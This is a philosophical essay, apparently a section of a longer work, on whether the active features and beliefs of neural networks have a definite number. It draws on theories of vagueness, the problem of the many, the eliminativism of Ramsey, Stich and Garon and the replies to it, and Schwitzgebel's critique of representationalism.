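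The test is so easy to pass because the hardware is digital. Müller, in *Representation in Digital Systems*, distinguishes several levels at which we can describe a computer, and argues that a state is digital if it has the function of being a token of some type. On this view, an ink mark is the letter T because that is its function, and the same shape made by accident is not a T. Each bit in a computer's memory has the function of being 0 or 1, but a feature spread over thousands of stored numbers doesn't necessarily have the function of being on or off.

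The philosopher David Lewis sets a more demanding condition in *Analog and Digital* (1971). He considers quantities that jump from one value to another when an underlying quantity passes a transition point. For example, a computer might read a positive voltage as 1 and a negative one as 0. Lewis calls such a quantity differentiated if the underlying one never takes values at or near the transition points. For features, this means that no strengths occur close to the threshold. Unlike Goodman's requirement, this one depends on which strengths the network actually produces, so a threshold fails it if many of those strengths lie close by.

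Lewis also shows that distinct steps don't make a representation digital. In one type of analog computer, a switch adds one-ohm resistors to a circuit, and a resistance of 137 ohms represents the number 137. The switch has distinct positions, but the resistance still represents an amount. A feature might likewise take only the values 1, 2 and 3, each representing an amount, and it would be one feature at every value.

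The philosopher John Haugeland treated "digital" as a practical notion from engineering. As Lavagnino's *Digital and Analog Texts* presents his account, a digital device has a fixed set of types and can write, read and copy them without any change. The underlying physical states can still vary. When a hard disk writes a one, the result is closer to 0.95 if the old value was a zero and closer to 1.05 if it was a one. The disk's ordinary circuits read both as one, although special equipment can use the difference to recover the old data.

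To test a network this way, researchers could set a feature to 0.9 in one layer and check whether later layers respond as they do when it is 1. A network with a few repetitions of the rounding step designed by Hänni and colleagues would pass at nearly every feature strength, but experiments haven't shown that language models restore individual features this way.

Haugeland's standard allows occasional failures because an engineer only needs them to be rare. Müller similarly says that marks not clearly one letter or another are harmless as long as there are clear cases. One smudged letter seldom stops anyone from understanding a page, but it does matter for counting. If the smudge might be a T, the page has either 40 Ts or 41. A network could therefore process its features reliably even if their exact number is unsettled.

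These tests start from types that someone has already chosen. The usual account of vehicles, which follows Shea's *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), instead looks for types in the network's own processing. According to Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Shea's conditions include that a type should capture part of how the network performs its task, and that it should abstract away from particular weights and patterns of activation, so that different networks trained on the same task can share it.

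Some sharp thresholds matter less because different networks must be able to share a type. Suppose two training runs on the same data produce one network that responds to the sarcasm feature from a strength of 0.4 and another that responds from 0.6. Each threshold is a fact about one network's weights, but neither is part of the type they share. Later layers might instead respond a little differently to every strength, and processing would then give no reason to divide the feature's strengths into "present" and "absent".

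### Ignorance and the absence of a fact

A boundary may still exist even if nobody can locate it. Memory research offers a parallel. Neuroscientists have looked for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain, but they don't agree on what it is. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, separates two problems. "Vehicle disjunctivism" is the problem of choosing between candidates, since the engram might consist of molecules, synapses (the connections between neurons) or groups of neurons. "Vehicle indefinity" is the problem that each candidate has blurry boundaries. For example, if the engram is a group of neurons, it may be unclear which neurons belong to it.

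Feature thresholds raise the same difficulty. In one method that Mace describes, researchers genetically modify animals so that active neurons produce a fluorescent green protein. The researchers must still decide how strongly a cell has to fire to count, and they set this threshold by convention, by stipulation or by the resolution of their instruments. Including a few more neurons may approximate the same engram better or may pick out a different one. Neuroscientists often avoid this problem by ignoring detail, for instance by defining a group by the percentage of neurons active in a region. This makes the description easier to match across brains, but it doesn't show that the group is the real vehicle.

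Mace says that these are gaps in our knowledge, and that they exist partly because experimenters cannot hold the rest of the brain fixed while they change one component. In a neural network, experimenters can read every activation, change one feature from 0.41 to 0.40 without altering anything else, and record the effect on each later layer. Here the feature directions are also given, so experimenters don't have to choose between candidates. If it is still unsettled whether a feature is present, ignorance is a less plausible explanation than it is for an engram.

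Suppose a noisy decoder shows only that a feature's strength is between 0.3 and 0.5. This is ordinary ignorance, and a better decoder would reduce it. Now suppose researchers know that the strength is exactly 0.45 and know all of the feature's effects on later layers, but still can't say whether the feature is present. No further measurement of the network would help them. Either the word "present" has a boundary that they can't discover, or there is no further fact about whether the feature is present.

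### Twelve features

Suppose that twelve features have these strengths on one token:

1.0, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05

Suppose also that any threshold from 0.25 to 0.7 is an acceptable way to make "present" precise. A lower one would count traces that do almost nothing, and a higher one would leave out features that clearly matter. If a feature is present whenever its strength is at or above the threshold, the counts are:

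| Threshold | Features present |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 9 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.45 | 8 |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.5 | 7 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 6 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.7 | 5 |

The count varies only because of the four features between 0.3 and 0.6. Without them, every acceptable threshold would give a count of five, even though "present" is vague.

**Epistemicism.** Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries but that we cannot know where they are. On this view, one of the five counts is correct and nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose the boundary is at 0.49. Someone who says that a feature at 0.5 is present is right. But they would have said the same if it had been at 0.48, and they would have been wrong, so they were right by luck.

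This view keeps classical logic, in which every statement is true or false. Its main difficulty is explaining what could set the boundary at 0.49. Williamson's answer is that the boundary depends on how speakers use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we couldn't recognise the right rule for deriving the boundary from use even if we found it. Williamson's answer is even harder to accept for networks than for heaps. Researchers have spoken of "active features" for only a few years and have often chosen their thresholds for convenience, so there is little settled use for a boundary to depend on.

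Delia Graff Fara defended a version in which the boundary moves with the speaker's interests. A safety team looking for any sign of a dangerous goal might then correctly count more features than a team that wants a short summary of what the network is doing. This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but it makes the number of features depend partly on the interests of whoever is counting.

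**Supervaluationism.** Supervaluationists think our use of a vague word leaves its meaning undecided between several precise ones. They call a statement true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. "Between five and nine features are present" is therefore true. "Exactly seven are present" is neither true nor false, because it holds only for thresholds above 0.45 and up to 0.5. But "there is some exact number of features present" is true, because every threshold gives an exact number.

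The obvious objection is that "some number is correct" shouldn't be true if no particular number can truly be called correct. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require such a number, and they deny that there is one. Some add that we should expect this oddity if vagueness belongs only to language and not to the things we describe. This fits the twelve features well, because their strengths are stipulated to be exact and only the meaning of "present" is undecided.

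The limits of 0.25 and 0.7 are themselves open to question, because it is just as hard to say where acceptable thresholds begin as where presence does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It matters little here because no feature lies between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.8, so moving the limits within those intervals would not change the range of five to nine. In a trained model with features at every strength, any small change in the limits could change the range.

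**Degree theories** hold that a statement such as "this feature is present" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. If the degree equals the feature's strength, the twelve degrees add up to 6.7. This sum is the total amount of presence, not the number of features present, just as an office can have 6.7 full-time equivalents without employing 6.7 people.

If the sum is used as the count, ten features at 0.1 count as much as one feature at full strength, even though none of the ten is clearly present. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The total is 5.0 if the degree of presence is the square of the strength, and 8.4 if it is the square root. Both scales put the features in the same order as the strength itself does, and the strengths alone give no reason to choose among the three.

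Degree theorists also disagree about what follows for exact numbers. On one common set of rules, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "some" takes the highest available, and "not" subtracts a degree from 1. "At least seven are present" then has a degree of 0.5, the same as "the seventh strongest is present", and "at least eight are present" has a degree of 0.45. "Exactly seven" means at least seven and not at least eight, so its degree is the lower of 0.5 and 0.55. No other exact number has a higher degree, so "there is some exact number" is only half true.

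Dorothy Edgington proposed degrees of a different kind, which Igor Douven and Lieven Decock interpret as having the structure of probabilities. One way to apply this idea is to weight every threshold from 0.25 to 0.7 equally and define a statement's degree as the share of thresholds on which it holds. "Exactly seven" then has a degree of 0.11 and "exactly eight" 0.33, and "there is some exact number" is completely true.

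The table compares these results with those of a simple three-valued logic, in which statements are true, false or indeterminate and the four features between 0.3 and 0.6 are the indeterminate cases:

| Theory | "Between five and nine" | "Exactly seven" | "Some exact number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True | True or false, but unknowable | True |
| Supervaluationism | True | Neither | True |
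| Three-valued logic | True | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Degrees equal to strengths | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degrees as shares of thresholds | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |

**The participation ratio.** Researchers can also avoid the question of presence and calculate an effective number of features. The participation ratio is another measure of this kind:

(sum of the strengths)² / (sum of their squares) = 6.7² / 5.03 = 8.9

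A ratio of 8.9 means the activity is about as spread out as it would be over nine equally strong features. It doesn't mean nine features are present, because the ratio ignores overall strength. If every strength fell by half, the ratio would still be 8.9, but the acceptable thresholds would give counts anywhere from zero to seven. Twelve features at strength 0.05 have a ratio of 12, but no acceptable threshold counts any of them.

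Later layers of the network could respond to the sum, since a neuron that receives all twelve features with equal weights gets an input of 6.7. They would respond to a whole-number count only if an earlier step had rounded each feature to 0 or 1.

*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* gives a more general reason to doubt that the exact number of vehicles matters to a system. If only the number mattered, any state could replace another without changing the result. But on the usual account, states that a system treats as interchangeable are not distinct vehicles. Distinct vehicles influence behaviour through their separate effects, so an explanation of the behaviour would mention those effects and would not need the number of vehicles.

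### One belief with unclear parts

The twelve features might each belong to a different belief, or they might all be parts of one. In 1980, the philosopher Peter Unger raised a puzzle about things with unclear parts, known as the problem of the many. Many droplets near a cloud's edge are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. Depending on which of them we include, we get a slightly different collection of droplets, and each collection seems an equally good candidate for the cloud. So there seem to be either millions of clouds where we see one, or none.

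Suppose the five strongest features are clearly part of a single belief, the three weakest clearly aren't, and the four in between are doubtful. Each doubtful feature can be included or left out, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates for the belief. It would be absurd to conclude that the network has sixteen beliefs.

David Lewis offered two solutions in "Many, but Almost One" (1993). One is to count things that overlap almost completely as one, as we ordinarily do when we ignore tiny differences. This works well for clouds, whose candidates share nearly all their droplets, but less well for the sixteen candidates here. The smallest has a total strength of 4.5 and the largest 6.35, so they share only 71% of the larger one's activity.

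The other solution is supervaluationist. However we make "cloud" precise, exactly one of the candidates is the cloud, so "there is exactly one cloud" is true even though no particular candidate is definitely the cloud. This solution works even when the candidates overlap only slightly, so it also applies to the sixteen candidates, provided that every acceptable meaning of "belief" selects just one of them. The network then has exactly one belief, whose composition is indefinite.

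The argument for indeterminacy faces a serious difficulty, because a network can have exactly one belief even when four of its features are neither clearly present nor clearly absent. The number of beliefs is vague only if it is unclear whether some candidate is a belief at all, or whether two states are parts of the same belief.

### Vague number and vague existence

If the number of beliefs is vague, some beliefs may neither quite exist nor quite fail to exist. Many philosophers find vague existence hard to make sense of. Theodore Sider argued against it in the early 2000s. If it were vague whether certain things make up a further object, it could be vague how many things there are. Sider argues that this can't be vague, because a sentence like "there are exactly two things" needs only words such as "something", "not" and "the same as", which are not vague. Peter van Inwagen accepts that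 existence can be vague.

The number of beliefs can be vague whether or not existence can be, because the count depends on what the word "belief" applies to, and that can be vague. Suppose a room contains twelve men, of whom five are clearly bald, three clearly aren't and four are hard to classify. The number of bald men is vague, but nobody would say that any of the men half exists. Similarly, if a network has twelve patterns of activity, all twelve exist even if it is unsettled how many of them are beliefs. Vague existence becomes relevant only if a belief is a further object, distinct from the pattern, that comes into being when there is enough activity.

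"Belief" is also vague in more ways than "present". A state may do well on one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, such as accuracy, and badly on another, such as use. For example, a state with a strength of 0.8 might have little effect on the network's answers, while another with a strength of 0.3 has a large effect. Which state is favoured would then depend on whether the threshold is for strength or use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar difficulty with colours, where two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. The range of five to nine therefore need not apply to beliefs, even if each feature corresponds to one candidate. Applying it to beliefs also requires them to be separate items, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes.

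### Hills, clouds and features

Geography does not need an exact number of hills, and people who do need one can adopt a convention. British hillwalkers, for example, have a list called the Marilyns, which includes every hill that rises at least 150 metres above the surrounding land on all sides. Researchers can likewise agree to count features with a strength above 0.4, though the resulting number would depend partly on that convention. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell went further and regarded vagueness as a defect that a precise language should eliminate. Eliminating it from descriptions of features would lose little, because the list of twelve strengths contains everything that a count leaves out.

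Features are easier to count than hills in one respect. Two hills can merge into a ridge, but if the set of directions is fixed, "in French" and "about tennis" remain two features however strongly each is active. A network may also respond differently to a feature once its activation passes some threshold, whereas nothing in a landscape responds differently to a mound once it is high enough to be a hill.

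In other respects, features are harder to count. Heights are all in metres, but a coefficient of 1 may be large for one feature and small for another, so a common threshold only makes sense after someone has decided what counts as full strength for each. There may also be far more doubtful cases. If a model had 200 clearly present features and 2,000 doubtful ones, we could say only that between 200 and 2,200 were present. Those bounds are definite, but they would be of little use to someone who wanted to list the features.

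A comparison between two counts can be definite even when neither count is. Suppose that on another token the same network has seven features with strengths of 1.0, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.28, and that the same thresholds are acceptable. Between four and seven features are present, depending on the threshold, which overlaps with the first token's range of five to nine. But at every threshold from 0.25 to 0.7, the first token has at least one more feature than the second. So more features are present on the first token, as long as "present" means the same thing for both.

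Other comparisons remain unsettled. If a token has exactly six features, all at 0.75, its count is six at every acceptable threshold. It then has one more feature than the first token at thresholds above 0.6, but fewer than the first token at thresholds of 0.5 or below. Which token has more features depends on how we make "present" precise, even though one of the two counts is definite.

Changes can be definite too. If the feature at 0.1 rises to 0.9 and the other eleven stay the same, the count goes up by exactly one at every acceptable threshold, from between five and nine to between six and ten. A log of the kind Chalmers proposes could correctly record that this feature had become active, even though the number of active features was not definite before or after the change.

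## Whether beliefs have to be countable

A log can record a definite change in a network's active beliefs even if those beliefs have no exact number. But perhaps states without an exact number aren't beliefs at all. We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate items that a person can gain or lose one at a time. If nothing in a network fits that description, the network may have no beliefs, rather than an indefinite number of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made an argument of this kind about the human mind in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*.

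### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

According to Ramsey and colleagues, the common-sense view is that beliefs have contents, help to cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, meaning that each can come, go and act separately. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They call these three assumptions together propositional modularity.

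In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and either belief is enough to show that the butler is lying. When Clouseau draws that conclusion, on the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he reached it from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

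Older models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own node, so a researcher can delete one proposition or check which ones a search activated. Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, that has no such nodes. It has 16 input units, four hidden units, one output unit, 68 connection weights and five biases. They encoded each proposition as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

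Each answer depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped cause an answer. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would have added one node. But Network B's weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training a network twice on the same data from different random starting weights also tends to produce different weights throughout.

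Ramsey and colleagues also argue that common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as a natural group that psychology can generalise about. They say that networks that answer correctly about dogs' fur share no feature that the theory of neural networks could describe and that would support such generalisations. They conclude that if human memory works as these networks do, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, doesn't exist. The view that beliefs don't exist is called eliminativism. They defend only the conditional claim and take no position on whether human memory works this way.

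### Stored contents and active contents

Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defines what is special about such networks mainly in terms of superposition, in which a single state of the same resources represents several contents at once. A representation can spread over many units without being superposed. For example, a mosaic uses thousands of tiles for one picture, but the picture next to it uses different tiles. The sounds on a record are superposed, because the same stretch of groove carries every instrument in the orchestra.

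LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes van Gelder as applying the term "superposition" both to patterns of activity over the same units and to associations in the same weights. He also accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since some resources may be used to represent only some of the contents.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument concerns superposition in the weights, whereas interference between active features arises from superposition in the activations. On Chalmers's account, the weights encode dispositional beliefs and the activations encode occurrent ones. A network could therefore store its beliefs in a form too mixed to count and still have a definite number of them active at a given moment. It could also store a definite number of beliefs but have no definite number active.

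Ramsey and colleagues consider whether activation patterns could be beliefs. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activity levels of 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern might be the belief. They object that the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, whereas beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. This is a good reason not to identify patterns with dispositional beliefs, but occurrent beliefs are supposed to be temporary. They also argue that a network has only one pattern at a time, so patterns can't account for a person's many beliefs. This doesn't follow, because on van Gelder's definition one pattern can represent many contents.

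They also concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden system of discrete coding in such networks. The binding subspace that Feng and colleagues found in a language model's activations resembles such a system, but it provides little evidence about how the weights store facts.

### Replies to the eliminativist argument

Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the assumption that if two representations share the same nodes and connections, one can't be causally active without the other. They present a network as a counterexample. A network with only two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose that

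output = 4 × first input + 2 × second input

Weights of (4, 2) give an output of 6 for the inputs (1, 1) and 2 for the inputs (1, −1). These weights are the sum of (3, 3), which stores the first association, and (1, −1), which stores the second, so each weight contains part of both. The second association contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the output when the inputs are (1, 1), so subtracting (1, −1) from the weights leaves the first output at 6 and changes the second from 2 to 0. Each association can therefore be used or removed without the other, even though they share both weights.

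This works because the two inputs are at right angles. If they overlapped, each association would add to the other's answer, just as overlapping feature directions add to each other's readouts. In Network A the inputs for the sixteen propositions overlap heavily, with cosine similarities between 0.29 and 0.89, so any separation would have to come from the hidden units.

One could object that the causally discrete features of Forster and Saidel's network aren't truly distributed. But if "distributed" excludes every network whose contents can act separately, it is an open question whether brains or language models are distributed.

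Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to a different step. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a given proposition plays no causal role because no discrete part of the network represents that proposition. They assume without argument that a cause has to be a discrete part. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists rightly say that the gene causes the condition, although the gene's complicated chemical structure probably has no special place in the laws of biochemistry.

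Egan also thinks our common-sense idea of belief requires very little of the brain. It treats beliefs as inner causes with contents and leaves open what they are made of. Children can attribute beliefs competently by about six, and there is no evidence that they have any view about whether the underlying structures are discrete. Bogdan (2015) likewise denies that common sense assumes a definite mental architecture. But Egan allows that some discoveries would show that a system has no beliefs, such as the discovery that Martian scientists control its every movement remotely.

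This reply allows beliefs to be causes, but it doesn't guarantee an answer about which of Clouseau's beliefs led to his conclusion. Geneticists can study what happens when one gene differs and the others stay the same. If every possible change to Clouseau's brain that affected the role of his belief about the hotel equally affected the role of his belief about the train, the comparison with genes would give us no reason to say that one belief rather than the other led to the conclusion.

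In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes and criticises a test that the philosopher Andy Clark proposed for such cases. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing that there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. The test does not require a separate structure for each belief. Stich replies that it fails when the person has another belief that would have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then implies that the train belief was not the cause, although it was.

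Clark also denied that common sense makes assumptions about inner organisation, but he didn't want to count a robot that follows a giant table of instructions as a believer. Stich (1994) explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Clark therefore added two requirements. A creature that grasps a concept must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich objects that his cat surely can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet his family would insist that it has beliefs. He concludes that only empirical work can establish what ordinary people assume about belief.

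Another way to keep beliefs is to treat them as approximations. Smolensky argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He compared the relation between networks and older models of the mind to that between quantum and classical mechanics. If so, talk of separate beliefs could be inexact but still useful, as classical mechanics is for tennis balls. Stich replied in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that the consequences might be much more radical than Smolensky suggested. Ramsey and colleagues preferred a comparison with the replacement of caloric, a nonexistent fluid once believed to be heat, by the motion of molecules.

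Their claim that networks with the same belief have no describable feature in common is too strong. Every network of Network A's design that accepts "Dogs have fur" has an output above 0.9 for the input 11000011 00001111. This inequality defines a region in the 73-dimensional space of possible weights and biases, so the networks do share a feature that the theory of networks can describe. It is less clear whether being in this region predicts anything else about how a network behaves, as it would have to if these networks formed a natural group.

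Stich himself came to doubt that arguments like these could ever establish eliminativism. Even if common sense wrongly assumes that beliefs have a definite number, we can conclude that beliefs don't exist only if a word refers to nothing whenever the theory behind it contains an error that large. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but he was still referring to things that existed. But if a word could refer to something despite any amount of error, we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, so "there are no beliefs" probably has no determinate truth value. An indeterminate count is therefore at most evidence that common sense is mistaken about beliefs, and we need a further argument to conclude that there aren't any.

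### Four theses about representation

An indeterminate count does more damage to some theories of belief than to others. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, criticises a strong form of representationalism, the view that a belief is a mental representation in a suitable role. He associates this strong form with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum, and attributes four theses to it:

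- *Presence*: in the standard case, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content somewhere in their mind.
- *Discreteness*: the representation is either present or absent, and never 23% present.
- *Kinematics*: rational actions and inferences come about when beliefs and desires interact because of their particular contents.
- *Specificity*: each action or inference comes from activating specific representations, as opposed to other, closely related ones.

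Half-active states conflict directly with Discreteness. Schwitzgebel adds that representationalists can allow "brief or rare exceptions", since few borders in nature are perfectly sharp. In a neural network, every activation lasts only as long as the processing of one token, so being brief doesn't make a half-active state an exception, and representationalists have to argue that such states are rare.

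Existing measurements suggest that features are often half-present. Weak activations were common in the dictionaries that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, though some of that weakness probably comes from the dictionaries themselves. Most weak features are also not beliefs, and researchers have not measured how often the states that a language model uses as beliefs are half-present.

Even if each state is rarely partially present, the number of active states could often be indefinite. Suppose a network has 200 candidate states on each token, and each has a 1% chance of being partially present, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is partially present is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the count would be indefinite on 87% of tokens. For the count to be exact on 95% of tokens, each state could be partially present on only about one token in 3,900. A representationalist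 can therefore be right that exceptions to Discreteness are rare, even if a network seldom has an exact number of active beliefs.

### Tacit beliefs

Presence faces a separate difficulty even if every representation is wholly present or wholly absent. In Schwitzgebel's example, Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Leaving aside an endless series of beliefs about numbers, like the one about the planets, she could describe the beer by brand, price, location, container and several other properties. Nine properties with ten possible values each give a billion combinations, so Cynthia plausibly has about a billion closely related beliefs about the beer. Storing only 1% of them separately would still require ten million representations for this one small part of her life.

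Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which a person stores explicitly, from tacit beliefs, which the person could quickly derive from them. Schwitzgebel thinks this abandons Presence for nearly all beliefs. The definition of tacit belief is also too broad. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3. But most people have no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until they do the sum.

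The distinction between stored and derived beliefs might also not correspond to anything in the network. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on 16 of the 21 combinations of three animals and seven properties, and report that it also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16. The network uses the same weights for these answers as for all the others, so there is no obvious line between what it stores and what it derives.

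Some representationalists think that response times could distinguish stored beliefs from inferred ones, because retrieving a stored representation should take less time than making an inference. Someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should accept it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate this difference from differences in how long the sentences take to understand.

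Counting only occurrent beliefs doesn't avoid the problem. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, Specificity implies that there is a fact about which of her billion representations became active. It might be "there's beer in the fridge", "there's Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", both, or 37 others. Schwitzgebel (2023) calls this the Problem of Causal Specification in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* and considers it a sign that the theory misdescribes the mind.

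### Evidence for discrete, structured representations

Defenders of strong representationalism reply that only structured representations explain some well-established results in psychology. For example, people asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and more accurate than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the correct piles are identical. According to representationalists, the second group represents the task with two negations, which take extra work to process. A theory that mentions only dispositions doesn't explain why the second group is disposed to sort more slowly.

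In another experiment, from 1959, people did a dull task and then agreed to tell others it had been fun. Those paid $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that the $1 group had lied for no good reason, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they unconsciously changed their belief about the task. A third case involves logical inference. After people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", a 3 flashed too quickly for them to notice makes them respond faster to an 8. An 8 doesn't have the same effect on their response to a 3, so the inference seems to follow the structure of the sentence.

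These results are good evidence that beliefs have parts and that particular beliefs have particular effects, which supports Kinematics. They are weaker evidence for Discreteness. Each compares averages over many people or trials, and a representation with the right structure could have a small effect when weakly active and a larger one when strongly active.

Representationalists can also explain many apparent cases of partial belief without giving up Discreteness. Suppose someone slowly forgets an acquaintance's name, until they can recognise it but no longer recall it. The representation may still be wholly present in memory, while access to it comes in degrees. This plausibly defends discrete stored beliefs, but it helps little with occurrent ones, because if access comes in degrees, being occurrent probably does too.

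### Belief as a map or a single state

Other theories give no reason to expect a definite number of beliefs. In "Reduction of Mind" (1994), David Lewis considered the possibility that mental representation works like a map rather than a list of sentences. If so, he wrote, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and we have beliefs the way we have the blues or the mumps.

A map of ten towns shows the 45 distances between pairs of towns, which towns lie north of others, which three form the largest triangle, and so on. Nobody can say how many facts the map contains, but it is still accurate or inaccurate, and drivers can navigate with it. If a network represents a situation in this way, as the Othello model may represent its board, being unable to count its beliefs is no sign that something is wrong with it.

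A map can also explain a particular action. If a driver turns left at the church because the map shows a bridge there, altering that corner of the map would change the turn, while altering a distant corner would not. Clouseau's case is harder, because if we altered only what his map shows about the train, what it shows about the hotel would still support the same conclusion. The map view allows for an answer about which one he relied on, but that answer depends on which part of the map he consulted, and so on facts about how the mind reads the map.

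The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), also begins with a single belief state, which is the set of ways the world might be that the person has not ruled out. The person believes a proposition if it is true in all of those possibilities, so separate beliefs are only different descriptions of one state.

We can count beliefs on this view, but the number means little. Three independent yes-or-no questions divide the possibilities into eight. If a proposition is any set of these possibilities, someone who knows all three answers has one possibility left and believes every proposition that includes it, for a total of 2⁷ = 128. If we add a fourth question that the person has no opinion about, such as whether it is raining in Lima, there are 16 possibilities and the person has ruled out all but two. They now believe 2¹⁴ = 16,384 propositions, 128 times as many as before, although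 they have learned nothing.

Clouseau's inference is harder to explain on Stalnaker's view than on Lewis's. In every possibility where the hotel is closed and the train isn't running, the butler's story is false. So if Clouseau has a single belief state, he already believes that the story is false before he thinks about it, and there is no inference to explain. Stalnaker's solution is to let a person have several belief states that are not fully integrated. Lewis reported that he once believed that a street and a railway were roughly parallel, and also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. If Clouseau keeps the hotel in one state and the train in another, we can ask which state he combined with the butler's story. But this gives us several things to count again, and the boundaries between belief states may be just as vague as the boundaries between beliefs.

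### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel prefers dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of tendencies to act, feel and think, rather than an inner item. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tends to say so, skate warily, warn other skaters and imagine accidents. A person may have some of these tendencies and lack others.

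In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes several people who seem to believe something but don't consistently act on it. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, and her grading shows the same bias. Ben reads that a bridge is closed, understands that he needs another route, and drives to the bridge the next morning anyway. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether the computer is stable, but a full description of when it crashes covers everything about its stability.

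Other philosophers disagree about such cases. Some say Juliet believes what she sincerely judges, and others say her behaviour shows her real belief. Some say she switches between the two beliefs, or that she holds both at once. The view that she holds both suits representationalists who think people store beliefs in separate fragments. On this view, Juliet's egalitarian belief guides her speech and her racist one guides her quick reactions.

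In-between believing is different from the partial activation of a representation. Juliet's tendencies conflict across many situations, and they could conflict even if every representation in her brain were always fully on or fully off. If a half-active state reliably produced all the right behaviour, a dispositionalist would have no reason to call the belief partial. So interference between features matters to a dispositionalist only if it affects what the system is disposed to do.

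Schwitzgebel also accepts in this paper that representationalism can allow for in-between cases. He blames metaphors such as the "belief box", into which the mind supposedly puts its representations, for making belief look like a yes-or-no matter. A representationalist could therefore drop the claim that beliefs are discrete, which belongs to the strong version he later criticises, and keep the rest.

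Dispositionalism has the most difficulty explaining which belief caused an action. Its critics point out that a glass doesn't break from fragility alone, since something has to hit it. Similarly, Clouseau's standing tendency to believe that the train isn't running can't lead him to act without some event in his mind. Ramsey and colleagues make a related argument that if beliefs are dispositions of a network, there is no obvious way to say that one belief helped produce a given answer and another did not.

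Schwitzgebel accepts that some mechanism produces the behaviour, but he denies that there must be an exact answer about which content was responsible. This seems right for Cynthia. "She believes there's beer in the fridge" and "she believes there's Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door" describe much the same state at different levels of detail, and it would be odd to insist that only one explains why she got up. His view is less convincing for Clouseau, because the hotel and the train are separate facts. If Clouseau learned that the hotel had reopened, it would matter which of the two he had relied on.

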